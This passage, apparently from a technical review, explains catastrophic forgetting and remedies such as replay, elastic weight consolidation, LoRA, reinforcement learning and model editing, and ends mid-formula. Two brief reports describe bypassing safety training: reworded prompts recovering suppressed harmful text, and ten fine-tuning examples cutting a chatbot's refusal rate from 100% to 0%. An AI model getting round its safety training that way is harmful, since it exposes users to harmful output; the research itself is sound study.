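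Reservoir sampling lets in new items less and less often, which keeps the stored items spread evenly over the whole history. A buffer with 1,000 places that has seen 100,000 items holds 1% of them. If every new item instead replaced a stored one at random, an item would survive t later ones with probability (1 − 1/1,000)^t, the same exponential decay as in a two-state synapse. After 10,000 further items, its chance of remaining would be less than one in 20,000.

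An even sample can still miss rare items. If only 50 of the 100,000 items show a certain disease, the buffer will hold half an example on average, and about 60% of the time it will hold none. Selective rules are meant to reduce this problem, for instance by reserving places for each class or task, or by favouring items for which the network's predictions are uncertain. Favouring uncertain items risks keeping mislabelled ones, since predictions for those may also stay uncertain.

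In 2018, Kemker, McClure and colleagues compared several remedies on handwritten digits, bird photographs and sound recordings in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. In one test, networks learned half the classes and then the rest one at a time. The score was accuracy on all the classes taught so far, relative to that of a network trained on all its data at once. A system that replayed all its old data scored 0.818 on average. A version that replayed only the items for which its predictions were uncertain scored 0.790, and on the bird photographs it trained in 410 minutes instead of 1,123.

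Selective and full replay differed little on average, but they differed more on the bird photographs. There, selective replay preserved the original classes better but reached only 23% accuracy on newly taught ones, compared with 64% for full replay. Because both versions kept all the training data, the test supports selecting what to replay but provides little evidence about what a buffer should discard when it is full.

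### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay lets the weights change freely as long as the network still gives its old answers. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, instead tied each weight to its old value. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), appeared in a journal in 2017 and became a standard point of comparison. It drew partly on experiments in mice, in which learning a skill enlarged certain synapses and erasing the enlargement removed the skill. Like the synapses in the cascade model, a weight in EWC becomes harder to change once it has proved important.

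When the network has finished task A and starts on task B, EWC adds a penalty to the error:

total error = error on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of weight i, wᵢ\* is its value at the end of task A, and the sum runs over all the weights. The number λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, each pulling one weight back toward its old value. Fᵢ sets the stiffness of the spring on weight i.

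Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the network's predictions depend on a weight. It approximates how sharply the error on A would rise if that weight moved slightly from its value at the end of training on A. Calculating it requires only the squares of ordinary gradients, which takes little compute even for a large network.

The formula is based on Bayes' rule, which allows a learner to use what it concluded from A's data as its starting assumption for B, without needing A's data again. Representing those conclusions in full would require a probability for every combination of weights, which is far too much to calculate. EWC approximates them with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrow where Fᵢ is large.

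Suppose a linear unit with weights (1, 1) has learned to answer 1 for the input (1, 0), and must now learn to answer 3 for (1, 1). Ordinary training moves both weights to 1.5, which raises the old answer to 1.5 as well. The old answer depends only on the first weight, so F is 1 for that weight and 0 for the second. With EWC, only the second weight changes, and the weights (1, 2) give both answers correctly. If F were 1 for both weights, with λ also at 1, each weight would stop at 1.33 and neither answer would be right.

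EWC does worse on the earlier two-weight network, which has been trained on (1, 1) and must now learn the answer for (1, 0). Both weights matter equally to the old answer, so their springs are equally stiff. With λ at 1, training moves the first weight from 1 to 2 and leaves the second alone. The network then outputs 2 instead of 3 for (1, 0), and 3 instead of 2 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, because the old answer depends only on the sum of the weights. EWC misses this solution because each spring resists any change to its own weight, even if a change to the other weight would cancel the effect.

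### What EWC achieved, and what later tests found

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels in every image in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors, while earlier methods had managed two.

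They then trained a single network on sets of ten Atari video games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With ordinary training, its total score across the ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. The setup also helped, because the network returned to the same games several times and so had some chance to practise old ones. It also had a few weights reserved for each game and a separate replay buffer for each game it recognised.

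Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. The network played better when they put most of the noise on weights with low estimated importance than when they spread it evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to weights with an estimated importance of zero still harmed its play. They concluded that the method understated its uncertainty about which weights were unimportant.

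Later replications support the original digit result. In a 2025 study that reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues found that EWC significantly reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

Harder tests gave poorer results. In the comparison by Kemker and colleagues, these were the average scores:

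| Method | New classes one at a time | Same data with inputs reshuffled | Photographs and sounds in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.085 | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| EWC | 0.087 | 0.586 | 0.913 |
| Replay of all old data | 0.818 | 0.284 | 0.275 |
| Replay of uncertain items | 0.790 | 0.229 | 0.222 |

EWC was the best method when a network learned bird photographs and then sounds, or the reverse, perhaps because the two kinds of data have little in common. It was no better than ordinary training when new classes came one at a time. The two replay systems did badly on the other tests because they learned little of the new material. Both used the same unusual type of hidden layer, so these scores may reflect that design more than replay.

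Whether a network knows which task it faces makes a large difference. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three situations. In task-incremental learning, the network knows the task and only has to choose among that task's answers. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the inputs change, as with the shuffled digits. In class-incremental learning, the network has to choose among all the classes from every task. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) studied EWC only in task-incremental learning, citing earlier evidence that EWC performed poorly in the other two situations. In that study, springs weighted by importance worked significantly better than equally weighted ones.

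Class-incremental learning is hard for any method that only protects weights. Without replay, a network that learns cats and dogs first and horses later never trains on cats and horses together. Protecting the old weights may preserve its ability to tell cats from dogs, but doesn't teach it to tell cats from horses. Replay adds cat examples to the horse training data, so the network can learn the difference.

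EWC's weakness, however, comes partly from how it estimates each weight's importance. Liu and Chang (2026) showed in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* that the estimate shrinks as the network becomes more confident. For the weights that lead to the correct answer, it is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network assigns to that answer. This factor is 0.16 at p = 0.6 but 0.0001 at p = 0.99, which is 1,600 times smaller. EWC therefore gives the weakest protection to the items that the network has learned best.

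The remedy is to reverse the sign of the network's raw output scores only when calculating importance. A confident correct answer then counts as a large error, so the weights behind it are strongly protected from change. In one test, a network learned 50 classes of photographs and then another 50 in ten groups of five. Its final accuracy was 5.76% with the original method and 58.94% with the corrected one. Better estimates of importance solve only part of the problem, however. When the network learned 100 classes in 20 equal groups, the correction helped less, raising accuracy from 5.28% to 17.17%.

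Each task adds its own springs, which can make later tasks harder to learn. If nine earlier tasks each hold a weight at the same value with a stiffness of 1, and a new task pulls on it with the same stiffness, the weight moves only a tenth of the way to where the new task needs it. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* (2023) reports that performance on old tasks also became harder to maintain under EWC as the number of tasks grew.

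### Networks that grow

A network can keep tasks from competing for the same weights by adding new weights for each task. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes the progressive networks that Andrei Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016. A progressive network adds a separate network, called a column, for each new task and connects it to the existing columns so it can use what they have learned. Training changes only the new column and its connections, so what the network learned on earlier tasks stays intact.

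The drawback is that the system grows with every task. Ten tasks need ten columns, with 45 sets of connections between them if each column connects to all the earlier ones. The system also needs a way to select the right column. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that if the current task is always identified, using a separate network for each task already prevents all forgetting, so a more elaborate design is worthwhile only if it learns better or uses fewer resources.

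PathNet keeps the network's total size nearly fixed. It searches a large network for a good path through its units, trains that path for one task and then freezes it. New tasks can reuse frozen parts but cannot change them, so the network eventually runs out of trainable weights. In the test with reshuffled inputs, PathNet scored 0.706, the best of the methods that Kemker and colleagues compared, but it had the advantage of being told the task. On the bird photographs, its search took 1,385 minutes, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

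### When the old data are lost or private

The usual objection to replay is that it needs old data that may no longer exist or that nobody is allowed to keep. Liu and Chang cite privacy and limited memory, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that the stored data would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Storage is often the lesser problem. The replay systems that Kemker and colleagues tested needed at most about 190 megabytes, many times the size of the networks but very little for a modern computer. Repeatedly training on the old data can be a greater burden than storing them, and no buffer is acceptable if the data must be deleted.

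EWC needs the old data only once, at the end of a task, to calculate how important each weight is. The network's owner can then delete the data, but has to plan for this in advance. Pseudorehearsal needs only the old network, so it can begin after the data are gone. It does not guarantee privacy, though, because the made-up items protect old learning best when they closely reflect what the network learned, so they may also reveal some of it.

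French and Nick Chater combined the two approaches in 2002. They used random inputs to estimate how changing a trained network's weights would affect its error, then penalised those weight changes much as EWC does. According to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the calculation was slow, and researchers had applied such methods only to small models.

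## Capacity and forgetting in language models trained further

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first pretrain it to predict the next token in a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, such as medical questions or computer code. This sequential training can damage what the model learned earlier. Replay and elastic weight consolidation can prevent the damage only if some setting of the weights suits both the old data and the new. Marek and colleagues tested when a language model has the capacity for such a setting and when it has to forget in order to learn.

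### How much room a model has

Marek and colleagues used models with 6 million weights in several experiments. At a capacity of 2 to 4 bits per weight, a model of this size can hold 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

The more text a model trains on, the closer it gets to its capacity. To get the best model from a given amount of computation, developers pretrain on about 7 to 20 tokens per weight. But small models are cheaper to run, so some developers train them on far more, up to 60,000 tokens per weight. At 20 tokens per weight, a 6-million-weight model trains on 120 million tokens and can store 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token. At 17,000 tokens per weight, it trains on about 100 billion tokens and can store at most about 0.0002 bits per token. Marek and colleagues argue that long training brings a small model close to its limit, until it can learn something new only by forgetting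 something old.

### English, then Spanish

They first pretrained a small model on various mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving. No mixture gave low error in both languages. As with the two-weight network that had three items to fit, mixing the old and new data could not help.

They then fine-tuned two pretrained models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing what the models had learned. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not do both. With a weak penalty, it learned Spanish but got worse at English, and with a strong penalty, it kept its English but learned less Spanish.

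This comparison favours the briefly trained model, which was trained on 850 times less text per weight and so had less English to lose. Marek and colleagues therefore also pretrained models of different sizes to the same error on English. They fine-tuned each one on Spanish until it reached a set error, stopping after 100 passes through the data if it had not. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the larger models reached it with less forgetting, but the small ones did not reach it.

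Capacity therefore sets a minimum amount of forgetting. Most fine-tuning causes more than the minimum, and the excess depends on how the developer trains the model.

### Replay without the old data

The penalty that Marek and colleagues used is a form of replay. It adds a second term to the training error:

total error = error on new data + λ × replay error

As in elastic weight consolidation, λ sets how much the old learning counts. For the replay error, they run old text through both the model in training and a frozen copy of the original, and compare the probabilities that the two give to each possible next token. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

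KL = Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new one gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. The divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this penalty would allow the solution of 3 and −1 in the two-weight network.

Developers often keep their pretraining text secret, so someone who fine-tunes their model may have none of the original data to replay. But a language model can write text that resembles its training data. Marek and colleagues sampled replay text from a frozen copy of the model, an idea that goes back to pseudorehearsal.

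In the first experiment, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). With ordinary training, it completely lost each skill as it learned later ones. When it also trained on examples it had generated itself before starting each new task, it kept all four skills.

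A model with 205 million weights was trained on 30 billion tokens of general text, then on repeated passes through 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting general text. Forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. Training the model to predict the replayed text worked almost as well. On self-generated text, the two methods have the same gradient on average, but the KL penalty's gradient is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of only the one the model sampled.

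The largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights that had already been trained to follow instructions. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Such a model normally responds to a user's request, but it is hard to collect requests that cover everything it has learned, so they gave it only the marker that begins a text. It produced passages much like pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

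Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost entirely prevented this, whether it was used with the model's own text or with text from a different model's public training data. But training the model to predict the text from the other model's data caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a second set of unfamiliar text along with the Verilog.

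Developers who know in advance what a model will specialise in can also include specialist text in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that a small share of such text reduced forgetting during later fine-tuning and had little effect on general ability. The model started fine-tuning with a smaller error on the specialist text, so it had to change less.

### Smaller steps

The learning rate also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-weight models to the same error on English, then fine-tuned them to the same error on Spanish at different learning rates. Lower rates caused less forgetting, with or without replay. But once the rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of steps with no further benefit. With replay, the models could be trained at a high rate, and so finish sooner, without much forgetting.

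Lowering the learning rate did not prevent catastrophic interference in McCloskey and Cohen's network, but it can reduce forgetting in a large model. Nobody has fully explained why. A large model has many settings of its weights that fit the new data, and large steps may take it to one that is farther than necessary from where it started.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derived a limit on the damage from a single small step. Under some smoothness assumptions, it is at most roughly proportional to

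learning rate × √(error on the current batch)

The limit and the overlap formula from the 1990s both contain the learning rate and the error. The limit leaves out the formula's third factor, the overlap between old and new items, because it allows for the worst case. Prashant and colleagues therefore make the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the error, so a batch with an error of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with an error of 1. The model takes its smallest steps early in training, when it gets most of the new material wrong.

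They tested this by teaching two models facts about 200 invented authors. The table gives each model's accuracy on questions about these authors and the average change in its scores, in percentage points, on four tests of general ability.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general ability | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
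| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Rate adjusted to the error | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

A small fixed learning rate prevented most of the forgetting but also about half of the new learning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found a much better trade-off on other tasks. They taught a 7-billion-weight model to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored only 1 point lower on the new task than with the highest-scoring settings, and it kept 9 points more of its earlier ability.

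The results were less favourable on questions from the American bar exam. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 23 points but lowered performance elsewhere by 10 points. Limiting that loss to 2 points reduced the gain to 7. Gentle training may be enough when a task mostly draws on skills the model already has, but too weak when the model has to learn a lot of new material.

Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 14 billion weights. With some settings the model forgot catastrophically, while with others it learned nearly as much and forgot little or nothing. A lack of capacity cannot explain forgetting that disappears when the developer changes the learning rate.

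### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the pretrained weights and learns a correction to each chosen matrix, where the correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

Most evidence suggests that LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on 20 billion tokens of code scored 0.617 on a measure of retained ability with LoRA and 0.545 with ordinary fine-tuning. After similar training on mathematics, the scores were almost equal. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with ordinary fine-tuning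 in BERT, an older and smaller language model. Ordinary fine-tuning still had higher final accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned the tasks better. Marek and colleagues found an exception in the 205-million-weight model, where LoRA learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more general text.

The learning rate may account for some of the disagreement. Marek and colleagues used the same low rate for every method, although LoRA often needs a higher one. Their result still shows that training only a small number of values does not guarantee protection from forgetting. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*. In their simplified theory of attention, forgetting sets in once the correction passes a certain size, and even a low-rank correction can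 be large.

Replay may also help less when a model is trained with LoRA. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on a series of tasks. Replaying stored examples at regular intervals raised the average final score by less than 1 point. Replaying them at widening intervals, with more practice for the examples most at risk of being forgotten, raised it by about 2 points.

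### Learning from one's own answers

All the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, in which the model learns to reproduce text that someone supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several of its own answers to each question, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Several studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

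Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven sets of questions, one after another. Supervised fine-tuning left accuracy on each set an average of 10.4 points below its best, compared with 2.3 points for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. On a separate test of college-level knowledge, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

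The comparison was somewhat uneven. Supervised training used ten times GRPO's learning rate, which may have caused some of the extra forgetting. GRPO also learned some tasks less well, scoring 41.3% on questions about medical images, compared with 62.2% for supervised training.

Lai and colleagues attribute the advantage to selective updates. GRPO compares each answer's score with those of the other answers to the same question, so the weights do not change when all the scores are the same, as happens when the model gets every answer right or every answer wrong. Supervised training moves the model towards the supplied answer every time.

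*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a different explanation, which starts from the fact that a question often has many acceptable answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer A with probability 0.4, the equally correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally and tends to keep their proportions, so the model ends near 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If every supplied answer is B, supervised training raises the probability of B to 1. Both models are now always right, but supervised training has moved the model further from its original probabilities. The KL divergence, weighted this time by the new probabilities, is 2.3 after supervised training and 0.69 after reinforcement learning.

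One experiment took a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and digits, then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones. For an even digit, any even answer counted as correct. The KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. In language models with 3 billion weights, the figure was 71%. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well.

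Shenfeld and colleagues then identified the correct labels that would change the small network least and used them for supervised training. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On this account, old learning is better protected when the target answers are closer to what the model would already produce. Reinforcement learning uses such answers automatically because the model generates them. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers.

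Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, found supporting evidence without using reinforcement learning. Across 23 training datasets, models forgot more when their predictions shifted further. When the mathematics problems were kept the same and only the answers varied, long reasoning written by another model did the most damage. The model's own solutions, once checked for correctness, improved its mathematics and preserved its ability to write code.

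Training a model on correct answers can still change its earlier behaviour because of how the answers are worded. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a simple linear model trained on correct answers that share a particular style. The weight changes that fit the style also shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

The distance explanation is probably incomplete. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two kinds of training in a 3-billion-weight model and reports that reinforcement learning kept more of the model's internal circuits intact but taught it the new task more slowly. The paper also suggests that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

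Joshi and colleagues dispute that a model needs to learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. They reran the case in which *Retaining by Doing* had found that supervised training caused the most forgetting. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. This undermines comparisons that use one setting per method, but the question remains open because Shenfeld and colleagues had tried dozens of settings for each method and still found a clear gap.

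### Where reinforcement learning does forget

Reinforcement learning seems to cause more forgetting when the tasks are unfamiliar. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier studies had used old question sets, which models may have seen in pretraining. They chose five recent sets, on medicine, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts, and trained an image-and-text model with 4 billion weights on one set after another.

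With GSPO, another reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell 14 points, from 70.1% just after training on each task to 55.9% at the end. With supervised training, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning still led to less forgetting, but did not prevent it.

Many reinforcement learning methods include a KL penalty, usually applied to questions from the new task. Luo and colleagues found that this slowed learning of the new task and did not reliably prevent forgetting. Their analysis implies that the penalty should cover inputs from the old tasks, as it does in Marek and colleagues' replay.

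Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, found that average benchmark scores can hide serious losses on individual tests. They used reinforcement learning to train models on a single new subject, then tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. In the worst case, a model trained on medical questions lost 67% of its score on a test of counting objects in pictures. Scores on other tests rose, so the average barely changed.

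They prevented most of this with a penalty on changed predictions, using sequences of completely random tokens as the inputs. The worst loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1%, depending on the subject and the size of the model. Random strings had also worked in pseudorehearsal, and both methods needed many examples. Real examples gave better protection than random ones with 320 sequences, but the two were about equal with 640. Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests that skills close to the new subject still need realistic examples.

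These failures occurred in models that process images. Kumar and colleagues saw far less forgetting in four text-only models. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that language models trained further with reinforcement learning kept almost all of their ability to follow instructions.

### Editing one fact at a time

ROME and MEMIT, two editing methods from 2022, can change a single fact in a language model, such as who runs a company, by directly modifying matrices inside the model. They treat each matrix as an associative memory, in which a key represents the subject and a value represents the information the model retrieves about it. As in the delta rule, an edit adds the difference between the new value and the one the matrix currently returns for that key. Both methods also adjust the edit so that it has little effect on common keys.

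Each edit still affects other facts. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated fact by 1% of a full correction, in a random direction. Like the crosstalk in Hopfield's network, the total shift then grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching about 10% after 100 edits and 100% after 10,000.

Real models can deteriorate less smoothly. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli repeatedly edited language models with ROME and MEMIT. The models gradually lost earlier edits and general abilities, then collapsed abruptly.

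AlphaEdit, a later method, removes the part of each edit that overlaps with the keys of the knowledge it is meant to preserve, much as Kortge's novelty rule did for whole patterns. This lets a model take more edits before it deteriorates. But a matrix has a limited number of independent directions, and each one the method protects leaves fewer for later edits.

### From small models to the largest

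Most of Marek and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and only the Verilog test reached a billion. Most added a single new task, whereas developers often add many in succession. Marek and colleagues inferred how full a model was from its size and training, without measuring what it had stored. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link they report between KL divergence and forgetting remains untested in frontier models, the largest and most capable ones.

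Evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. In Marek and colleagues' tests, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining error. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study in which larger models forgot more. The two findings may be compatible, since a larger model has often learned more that it can forget, and its developer may train it with different settings.

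If the limit depends on tokens per weight, very large models may have plenty of room to learn more. A model with 500 billion weights that had read 30 trillion tokens would be at 60 tokens per weight, much closer to the model that learned Spanish freely than to the one that could not. A small model built for a phone may be closer to the second, in which case its developers would have to choose what to give up even with perfect replay.

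## Whether the old knowledge is erased or only out of reach

When a fine-tuned language model fails a test it used to pass, the knowledge may be gone from its weights, or the weights may still hold it even though the model no longer produces it when asked.

If fine-tuning erased a set of facts, the model should take about as long to relearn them as it first took to learn them, and practising some should do little to restore the rest. If the facts are only out of reach, the model should relearn them quickly, as in the old savings tests, and practising some should bring back others.

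Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the old answer from the network's internal activity. The probe should fail if the knowledge is gone and may succeed if it is only out of reach. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which probes recovered the answers to old tasks that the network itself no longer solved. But a probe learns from labelled examples of the old task, so it may have learned from them some of the knowledge it appears to find in the network.

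Another test is to try to restore the old knowledge without using the old data. Success is good evidence that the knowledge survived, but only if the repair could not have supplied it from another source, such as a saved copy of the original weights.

### Old abilities that return

Changing only the prompt can restore some abilities that a model appears to have lost. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) suggest that a model infers from the prompt which task it faces, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. They rewrote prompts so that a task looked less like the fine-tuning data but needed the same ability. They report that this brought back reasoning in ordinary language that models had lost when fine-tuned on code, as well as harmful text that safety training had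 suppressed in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since the weights had not changed, they must still have held these abilities.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" to mean a drop in performance that occurs when a model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. In one test, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This suggests that the model had kept what it learned about refusing, but a capable model might also quickly relearn such a general rule after losing it.

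Individual facts are a stricter test, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. In the first 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out what knowledge was left, the researchers took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on the questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was almost 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end of training. Unlike an ordinary savings test, this one did not retrain the model on the items it tested, so the model must already have held those answers.

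Even if the old facts survive in the model, it is not usable when it can't answer questions about them. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the drop in accuracy without stored data, and most left accuracy on the old questions at 22% or less. Freezing the model's lowest layers raised accuracy from 11% to 44%, still less than half the retrained model's accuracy.

### A shift that hides many facts at once

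Palit and colleagues found that old facts can return while a model trains only on new ones. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown or employer, they randomly split the possible answers between the two groups. Once the model could recall everything, they trained it on 500 new people.

When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When they came only from B's list, recall of group A fell to 12%, partly recovered without any further training on group A, and then declined slowly. In a version with feedforward layers, which ordinary language models have, recall of group A fell to 53%, rose to 93% and later declined to 75%.

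Even at the 12% low point, the model had kept most of the information. Among the answers on A's list, it still ranked the correct one first for 86% of the facts. Suppose it scores three possible hometowns for someone in group A, giving 5 to Boston, which is correct, 3 to Chicago, which is also on A's list, and 2 to Paris, which is on B's list. If training on the new people adds 4 to every city on B's list, Paris now scores 6 and beats Boston. But Boston still beats Chicago, and subtracting the 4 makes the answer correct again.

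The shift comes from overlapping patterns inside the model, which is also how researchers explained interference in the 1990s. Hometown questions are all worded alike, so their patterns overlap, and each training step on a new person also moves the patterns for people learned earlier. These movements point the same way and add up when all the new answers are on B's list, but mostly cancel when the answers come from both lists.

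Palit and colleagues trace the recovery to normalization, a step in which a transformer rescales each internal pattern to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a pattern that identifies one person has length 3, and the common shift, at right angles to it, has grown to length 4. The whole pattern then has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the personal part to 0.6. This shrinking helps at first with the new people, whose personal parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, shrinking them is harmful, so training reduces the shift for old and new people alike. In a simplified model without normalization, the old facts never came back.

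Training also makes small changes that differ from one old fact to the next. Nothing reverses them, so they accumulate and cause the slow decline at the end. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the transformer's scores, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. In the simplified model, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised recall of the others from 17% to 50% at the lowest point, but only from 54% to 62% at the end. Replaying a few facts can bring back others that a common shift has hidden, but does little for facts lost through these individual changes.

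They then tested a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, which recalled 87% of 422 facts before further training. They trained it either on invented people or on real products and their manufacturers, then edited the weights. The change in each weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers and scaled by a strength called its singular value. The edit removed the strongest pattern from each matrix's change. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

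| New facts | Steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. If a product is a car model, its maker is probably a carmaker, so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts. Training therefore doesn't reverse the shift, and the old facts stay hidden.

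The edit also removes some of the new learning, so part of its benefit could come from undoing training. To check this, Palit and colleagues tested the unedited model at the point when it had learned 66% of the product facts. It still recalled 72% of the old facts, compared with 79% for the edited model. Stopping training earlier would therefore have achieved most of the improvement from 55% to 79%. At an earlier stage, with 34% of the new facts learned, the edit had a clearer advantage of 88% to 73%.

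### Damage that later repair cannot undo

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the part of a model where forgetting happens. They trained models on Korean text, freezing a different group of weights in each run, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and code. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to that group must have contributed to it.

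Much of the forgetting depended on the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text. A language model chooses its next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its output embedding, a list of numbers specific to that token, and the model's final internal activity. In five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the model, between the input and output embeddings, removed at most 12%.

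These embeddings move even when their tokens never appear. Each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others, so Korean text keeps pushing English tokens down. The push is tiny but steady, and Adam, a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes, enlarges it. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. For a steady gradient g, the step is roughly

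learning rate × g / (|g| + ε)

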